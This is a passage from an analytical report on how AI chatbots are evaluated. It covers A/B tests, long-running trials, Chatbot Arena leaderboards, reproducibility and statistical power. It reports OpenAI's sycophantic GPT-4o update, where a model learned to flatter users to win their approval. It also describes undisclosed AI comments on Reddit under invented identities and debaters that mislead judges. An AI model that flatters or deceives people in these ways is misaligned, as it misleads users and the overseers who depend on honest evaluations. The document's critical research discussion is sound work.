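OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

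Users may well have liked the new version, as the A/B test indicated. Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated flattering answers higher, even though those answers made them less willing to repair a relationship. A thumbs-up doesn't measure what happens to the relationship afterwards. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among its A/B test measures. If a model has learned in training to earn those clicks, a test that counts them is unlikely to reveal the problem.

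The episode is much weaker evidence about what made the model sycophantic. OpenAI changed several things at once, and it calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but their effects could have added up. Suppose users notice flattery only above 10 points on some scale, and each of three changes adds 4. Users would notice the 12 points from all three changes, but not the 8 from any two. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have to train a version with every combination of the changes, or eight versions for three changes. Neither account includes such a comparison.

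### A month with a chatbot

OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and they talked about personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they wanted. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

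In the paper's October 2025 revision, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the researchers had not randomised how much anyone used it. Someone who is getting lonelier might turn to a chatbot more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm. OpenAI's summary of the first version also described these links as correlations. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign some people to longer daily sessions.

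The trial had no group without a chatbot either. Participants were less lonely on average at the end, but they might have become less lonely anyway. They used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, so the lack of significant effects is weak evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

Kirk, who also led the PRISM project, ran a larger trial that varied the model's behaviour itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a pattern that engineers add to a model's internal activity to change how it behaves. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made the model warmer and more eager to befriend the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers created five versions by varying how much of the vector they added or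 subtracted.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census and randomly assigned each person to one version of the model. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later (87% completed), so the researchers could compare repeated use with a single exposure.

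| Participants' reports, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold ones, average over the month | Change in that gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | None detected |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Shrank |

Developers usually collect ratings after brief conversations. In this study, ratings from the first session gave the warm versions an 11-point advantage, almost three times their advantage after a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate people's long-term approval of such behaviour. About half of the decline came from people growing bored with the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people getting used to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per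 session.

The increase in sadness is harder to interpret because it came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. But people also felt less understood as sadness grew, and users of the warm versions became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, in which people enjoy something less but still seek it out. They found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks.

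The null result in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) deserves more weight than one from a small trial would, because the study had 183 participants. With two groups of equal size, a simple comparison of final scores would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues' trial falls between a laboratory experiment and a field trial. Participants went about their lives between sessions, but the researchers told them how often to talk to the chatbot and what to talk about. People who had chosen the chatbot themselves might tire of it more slowly, or might stop using it after two days.

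### Novelty, dropouts and users who affect one another

The fading appeal of the warm versions is an example of a novelty effect, in which people respond to a change because it is new. Users may also dislike a good update at first, until they have learned how it works. Researchers usually address this by running the trial for longer and plotting the difference between the groups week by week. They can also see what people do when nobody is reminding them. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a trial that prompted people to use a therapy chatbot for four weeks, then stopped the prompts and assessed everyone again four weeks later.

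Longer trials lose more people, and the people who leave are rarely typical. Suppose 1,000 people get each of two versions, and 200 in each group are dissatisfied. If 150 of the dissatisfied users of one version quit because it annoys them, a survey of those who remain will find 94% satisfied, compared with 80% for the other version, so the more annoying version will look better. Researchers should therefore count everyone they assigned and try to reach the people who left. They can also calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the result. With 11% missing from each group, the missing users of the warm versions would have to rate them about 36 points lower than the remaining users did to cancel out a 4-point gap, assuming that missing and remaining users of the cold versions would give similar ratings.

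Users can also affect one another, which biases the comparison between groups. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply for jobs and employers will interview 100 of them. A trial gives half of the applicants a new chatbot that writes better cover letters. That half gets 60 of the interviews and the control group gets 40, so the chatbot seems to raise the chance of an interview from 8% to 12%. But if everyone used it, each applicant's chance would be 10%, the same as before anyone did. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or workplaces to one version, but they then have fewer independent units to compare.

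The hardest threat to remove is the use of a short-term measure in place of a long-term one. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction makes sense, but a longer trial helps only if it measures the right thing. If people can grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, the number who come back after three months could rise even though satisfaction has fallen. A company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year, then ask them and users of the new version about their sleep, friendships and work, as well as about the chatbot. But by then the company would probably have replaced the new version too.

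### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website where self-selected visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, collects field data without running a trial. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It hides the models' names, which stops brand loyalty from affecting the votes, but it does not check whether the winning answer was correct or helped the voter.

Voters also respond to length and formatting. In 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction that estimates the influence of style from the votes:

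P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + w × (style of A − style of B))))

If style means length, w measures how much extra length helps a model win votes. Suppose model A wins 62% of votes against an equally good rival only because A's answers are longer. The ordinary formula would give A a lead of 0.49, while the corrected one would attribute that lead to length and rate the two models equally. The correction can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so a model whose answers are longer because they are more thorough may get too low a score.

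*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism, based on about two million votes covering 243 models. It found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of 10 versions raised a company's score by about 100 points, enough for its model to win an otherwise even contest 64% of the time.

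The site's operators disputed this in a public statement, saying that they publish the score of the model a company releases, not its best score from testing, and that the simulation counted real differences between models as luck. Arithmetic partly supports them. With 3,000 votes per version, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points. If all the versions were equally good, the highest-scoring of 10 would gain about 10 points by chance, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 13. Most of a 100-point gain would therefore have to come from versions that voters really preferred.

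A company with 27 attempts at a leaderboard can find the version that best suits the leaderboard's voters, which a company with one attempt can't do. The score is also of little use if the public gets a different model. In April 2025, Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the model that people could download.

Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They take this as evidence of overfitting, but a model could also improve on such questions by getting better at answering what people ask. Testing the same models on questions from other users would help distinguish between the two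 explanations.

The site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the rankings because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each model's strength is fixed. If visitors start asking more programming questions, a retired model's score will still be based on the easier or different questions that visitors asked before.

Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site, as they acknowledge. Their main proposals would be useful whoever made them. They want the site to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

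### An experiment without consent

Unlike Arena's visitors, who know that they are comparing models, the people in a University of Zurich experiment on AI persuasion did not know that they were taking part in a study. Over about four months in late 2024 and early 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some comments were written under a false identity, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. To personalise others, a language model guessed the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

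The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators informed members in April 2025. Many members were furious. The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers replied that people would have behaved differently if they had known, and that a member of the team had checked each comment before posting it. They eventually decided not to publish the results.

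A draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Even setting the ethics aside, this is weak evidence that AI is more persuasive than people, because the team randomised which kind of AI comment a post received but not whether the reply came from an AI system or a person. Ordinary members choose which posts to answer and may put little effort into a reply.

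The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable, because people who know they are talking to an AI may be more guarded, but it didn't justify inventing a rape victim. Many useful trials need no deception. Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI persuasion with people who had agreed to take part. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and monitored participants' welfare throughout. People can agree to receive one of several versions of a chatbot without learning which one until the end, and can be free to leave at any time.

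Company A/B tests are a less clear case. Users typically consent by accepting terms of service that few people read, and they seldom hear about specific tests. Yet releasing an update to everyone without a test exposes far more people to the company's mistakes, also without asking them. The volunteer phase that OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o episode would address consent, but enthusiasts are likely to sign up first, and they may react differently to a flattering chatbot than other users would.

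## How far can the results be reproduced?

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o, because the company withdrew the model. Published experiments are easier to check. Researchers can rerun the analysis on the original data to see whether it produces the published numbers. They can also repeat the study with new participants to see whether the result depended on the original ones, and test the claim with other questions or AI systems to see how widely it holds.

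Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment and found a less hopeful explanation for the same scores. Carro and colleagues tested debate with new topics, debaters and judges all at once, which makes their results harder to interpret than those of a repeat that changes only the participants.

Whether a repeat succeeds also depends on what it is supposed to match. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction by Cohen and colleagues between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. In Michael and colleagues' debate experiment, the value was 84% accuracy, the finding was that debate beat consultancy, and the conclusion was that debate helps people supervise experts they can't fully trust. A repeat that gave 75% for debate and 65% for consultancy would not reproduce the value but would support the finding.

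Researchers often can't reproduce a score even when a program calculates it. *AllSummedUp* (2025) cites a 2021 review of language research in which only 14% of exact repeats succeeded, although the researchers had the original resources. Belz (2025) notes in *QRA++* that nearly all of the review's 513 pairs of scores came from automatic measures, so disagreement between people can't explain most of the failures.

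### Few studies publish enough to repeat

ReproHum, a British-funded project with partner laboratories in many countries, set out to learn what makes human evaluations of language systems reproducible. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report that the project struggled to find evaluations it could repeat. They began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded those with no new human evaluation, or with one that would cost over $2,000 to repeat or need specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 had enough published detail for someone else to repeat the experiment.

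The team emailed the authors about all 116 papers and received replies for 39% of them. Many of those who replied could not help, most often because they had left a student post and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with complete details for 20 experiments from 15 of the 116 papers (13%).

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report that they chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. The flaws included reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running. The project therefore changed its plan from copying each experiment to correcting and standardising its design, having two laboratories run it, and comparing their results.

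To check the 5% figure, the team searched 20 randomly chosen papers for the same details and found them in one. That result alone is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 25%, but it agrees with the larger sample.

Reporting may have improved a little since then. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. About 23% did not give the number of evaluators, compared with 51% in the ReproHum sample, though the two teams selected papers differently. Only about half included the instructions given to evaluators. The typical paper reported seven of the 20 details that another team might need.

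### What the repeats found

ReproHum eventually arranged many repeats of experiments whose authors had agreed to share full details. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments. In each experiment, people judged texts from two to six systems.

The researchers measured how far apart scores were with CV*, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, corrected for small samples. For two studies, CV* almost exactly equals the gap between their scores as a percentage of the average score, with scores on a scale that starts at zero. The researchers treated values up to about 10 as good, up to about 30 as medium, and higher values as poor.

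| What people judged | Evaluators in the original and each repeat | Pairs of systems in the original order | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary was | 7, 7 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| Whether a paraphrase kept the meaning | Unknown, 120, 120 | 6 of 6 in both repeats | 5 in both |
| How readable a question and answer were | 5, 5 | 3 of 3 | 26 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept the meaning | 6, 6 | 6 of 15 | 30 |
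| Which of two summaries was better | 4, 4, 4 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 | 43, then 23 |
| Whether a definition contained an error (both evaluators had to agree) | 2, 2 | 1 of 3 | 59 |

Five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the same order as the original experiments. Across all eight, 29 of 41 pairwise rankings matched (71%), compared with about half expected by chance. Nine of the twelve mismatches came from the experiment on rewritten sentences, in which the system that scored highest in the original came last in the repeat.

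Repeating an evaluation doesn't always reproduce both the scores and the ranking of the systems. On the readability task, the new evaluators gave every system a lower score but ranked them in the same order. In the comparison of two summarising systems, one repeat agreed with the original about which system was better, but its scores were further from the original scores than those of the repeat that disagreed.

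Including the 2023 and 2024 rounds, there are 26 repeated evaluations. Eight have good values, 13 medium and 5 poor, using cutoffs of 10 and 30. Evaluations with more people and fewer possible answers tended to give closer results. In the two worst, people had to count things, such as redundancies in a text.

Some of that pattern may come from the formula, because CV* divides by the average and so exaggerates differences between small numbers. The original evaluators found errors in 16% of one system's definitions and the new evaluators found them in 57%, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had reported the share of definitions without errors, 84% and 43%, the same judgments would have given a CV* of about 64.

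These 26 evaluations are probably better than average, because their authors had kept the files and were willing to share them. They assess the quality of texts, so they are good evidence about the ratings used in RLHF but only indirect evidence about debate.

In psychology, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 published experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one, and the average effect was about half as large. These figures aren't directly comparable with ReproHum's because the two projects measured success differently, but they illustrate what happens when researchers run small studies and journals prefer positive findings.

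### How many judges does a study need?

Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 50% to 60%, and a team compares 100 judges who read debates with 100 who don't. Chance typically moves the difference between the groups by about 7 points, so a gain must be nearly 14 points to be statistically significant. The team has about a 30% chance of observing a gain that large. If it does, it will overstate the effect, and a repeat of the same size will fail about 70% of the time even though debate works.

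Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ at 50% and p₂ at 60%, n is about 385. A gain of only 5 points would raise n to about 1,560, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample.

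Repeated answers from the same person add less information, as they did in the preference datasets. If each judge answers ten questions, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of that judge's answers, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The study then needs about 730 judgments per group, which 73 people can supply by making ten each. That is far cheaper than recruiting 385 people to make one each. But an analyst who treated the 730 judgments as independent would report margins of error about 27% too narrow.

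None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues examined used a power calculation to choose its sample size. Among those that gave the number of evaluators, the median was three. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, three people give no more information than 30 independent judgments, however many questions they answer. The problem is smaller when the same three people judge both systems, because a strict evaluator lowers both systems' scores.

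### Questions are a sample too

Recruiting more judges makes a result more precise only for the questions they answer. Suppose debate helps by an average of 10 points on detective stories, with a standard deviation of 15 points between stories. Even with unlimited judges, a study of four stories would estimate the average benefit across all detective stories with a margin of error of about 24 points. With 40 stories, the margin would be about 5 points.

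Liu and colleagues' study of manipulative rhetoric used only four stories. The researchers calculated the confidence interval for their main result by repeatedly resampling the participants' responses. The interval therefore shows how much the result might vary if other people judged the same debates, but not how much it might vary with different stories.

Carro and colleagues' study was broader, but its 100 pairs of statements came from only ten topics, and each debater had to follow one line of reasoning throughout a topic. Ten questions about one topic, such as supersonic aircraft, are therefore less informative than ten questions about unrelated subjects.

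Researchers can make results depend less on the particular questions chosen by drawing questions at random from a large pool and giving each judge a different selection. They should then use a statistical model that allows for variation between questions as well as between people. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) say that identical experiments can give different results for reasons that include differences between samples of items, differences between evaluators, and poor practice. They recommend combining comparable studies in systematic reviews, but say that such reviews barely exist in this field.

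### Too many tests and late exclusions

When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5% significance level still gives a false alarm one time in 20 on average. A team that runs 20 independent tests of this kind has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. Someone who reads only about that result can't tell it from a real discovery.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by naming one main hypothesis in advance, that manipulation of any kind would shift verdicts. They then tested the four techniques separately and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The uncorrected values were 0.052, 0.105, 0.201 and 0.201. The corrected values are about 0.21, 0.32, 0.40 and 0.40. The last matches the third because a corrected value can't be lower than the one before it.

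The researchers also read participants' explanations and noticed that those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This difference is worth testing, but it was not one of the hypotheses. Because there were only four stories, it may only mean that physical evidence pointed to the culprit in the easier stories.

Choosing whom to exclude can have the same effect as running extra tests. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges are right after a debate and 50 of 100 are right without one, so p is about 0.16. The researchers then exclude people who read too quickly, which happens to remove eight judges from the debate group, all of whom were wrong. Accuracy after debate rises to 65%, and p falls to 0.03. Each exclusion may be defensible, but the researchers might not have looked for a reason to exclude anyone if the first result had been significant.

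Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants for either failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. A limit of 350 or 450 words would have been about as easy to defend, so researchers should choose the limit before they see any verdicts. They should also publish the result with everyone included, to show how much the exclusions change it.

### What a null result shows

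A non-significant result means chance could plausibly explain the difference. How much it counts against a real effect depends on the study's power. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a small effect, 0.2 standard deviations, when comparing people's accuracy after a conversation with the accuracy of the model alone. They also compared 96 people who had read arguments for both answers with 96 who had not. That comparison had only about 28% power to detect an effect of the same size, so its null result is weak evidence that the arguments made no difference.

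A confidence interval is more useful than the word "non-significant" because it shows which effects remain plausible. Suppose a developer would adopt a method only if it raised accuracy by at least 5 points. The interval for Recchia and colleagues' list of research points ran from −3 to +1 points, so the developer could reject it, at least for similar questions. The interval for debate's advantage over consultancy in Carro and colleagues' experiment ran from −6 to +24 points, which is too wide for the developer to either adopt or reject debate.

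Liu and colleagues avoided the mistake of treating non-significant results as proof that methods are equally good. Their four manipulation techniques had similar estimated effects, and a test for differences between them gave a p-value of 0.956. But each estimate had an interval more than 20 points wide, and they called the comparison inconclusive.

### Plans, transcripts and code

Preregistration helps readers distinguish a prediction from an explanation researchers thought of later. Liu and colleagues filed their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, and added an appendix listing how they departed from it and why. Departures are common and often sensible, for example when a website fails halfway through, but readers can judge them only if researchers disclose them.

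A clear prediction is also useful when it proves wrong. Recchia and colleagues predicted that people talking to a model would be more accurate than the model alone, then reported that they were not. Without the stated prediction, a reader might have thought the study was designed to make oversight look bad.

Sharing data and code lets other researchers find mistakes that peer reviewers miss. Chandna and colleagues discovered that the reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment never received the stories, which they could do only because they had access to the code. Carro and colleagues have also published their data and code, and Liu and colleagues have released their analysis code, questionnaire and anonymised responses.

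Even careful authors make reporting errors. Mei and colleagues used their own study to write a sample paragraph showing how briefly a paper can describe its human evaluation. The paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81%. Readers would not have noticed the discrepancy if only the sample paragraph had been published.

### When the model is gone

A psychologist can repeat an experiment from 1971 with the same printed questions, but a study of a commercial chatbot may be impossible to repeat exactly within a few years, because the company replaces the model or stops offering it. Recchia and colleagues named the exact version that wrote the answers in their second study, gpt-4-0613, which is better than writing "GPT-4". But other researchers can repeat the study with that version only while OpenAI still offers it.

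A language model can't be relied on to write the same text twice, but for many debate experiments, researchers can solve this problem by archiving the transcripts. Liu and colleagues released all 68 of their debates for this reason. Another team could show those debates to judges in a different country, or to trained lawyers, and change only the judges. Archiving doesn't work when judges take part in the conversation. In Carro and colleagues' version of consultancy, for example, the judge questions the adviser, so a new judge with different questions would need the original model.

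Researchers can also repeat conversations with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Kirk and colleagues used one for their month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, so another team could repeat the trial if it had the same steering vectors. Some variation would remain. *AllSummedUp* lists random number generators and hardware differences among the obstacles to exact repeats. A larger drawback is that open-weight models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, so they may not adequately test whether a very persuasive system could fool its judges.

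The third option is to repeat the study with each new generation of models. This gives the most relevant results, because AI companies need to know whether a method works on the systems they are about to train. But people change as well as models. When METR repeated its trial with newer tools, many software developers refused to work without AI, so the second group was no longer comparable with the first.

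Archived transcripts can help researchers tell whether a result changed because of the models or the judges. Suppose judges were right 80% of the time after debates in 2024, and new judges are right 70% of the time after debates between newer models in 2027. The researchers could randomly assign some of the new judges to read the 2024 debates. If these judges are right 80% of the time, the newer debaters probably caused the decline. If they are right only 70% of the time, the judges have probably changed, perhaps because they have become used to trusting AI. This design needs more participants, but without it researchers could not compare results across generations of models.

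### Does preregistration slow research down?

Some of the most useful work on debate could hardly have followed a fixed plan. In their physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new way to win. If they had registered the first set of rules and recruited several hundred judges, they would have spent months measuring a format they could see was failing. Speed matters more when a new model may make the study out of date before it is published. Mei and colleagues accept that teams revising a model rapidly may reasonably put speed before thorough reporting, but want them to say so openly.

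How much planning a study needs depends on what it claims. To show that a debater can fool a judge, researchers need a clear example that others can inspect, and the quickest way to find one is to try many things. If they claim instead that debaters rarely fool judges, they need an estimate of how often it happens, and they shouldn't get it by trying several analyses and keeping the best. A developer is more likely to rely on this second kind of claim when deciding whether a method is safe to use, so preregistration is most worth the delay for studies that make it.

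A team can do exploratory and confirmatory work in one project. It can explore freely with half of its questions, write down the resulting hypothesis and exclusion rules, and then test the hypothesis under those rules on the other half with new judges. This leaves fewer questions for the confirmatory test, so the team may have to write more at the start.
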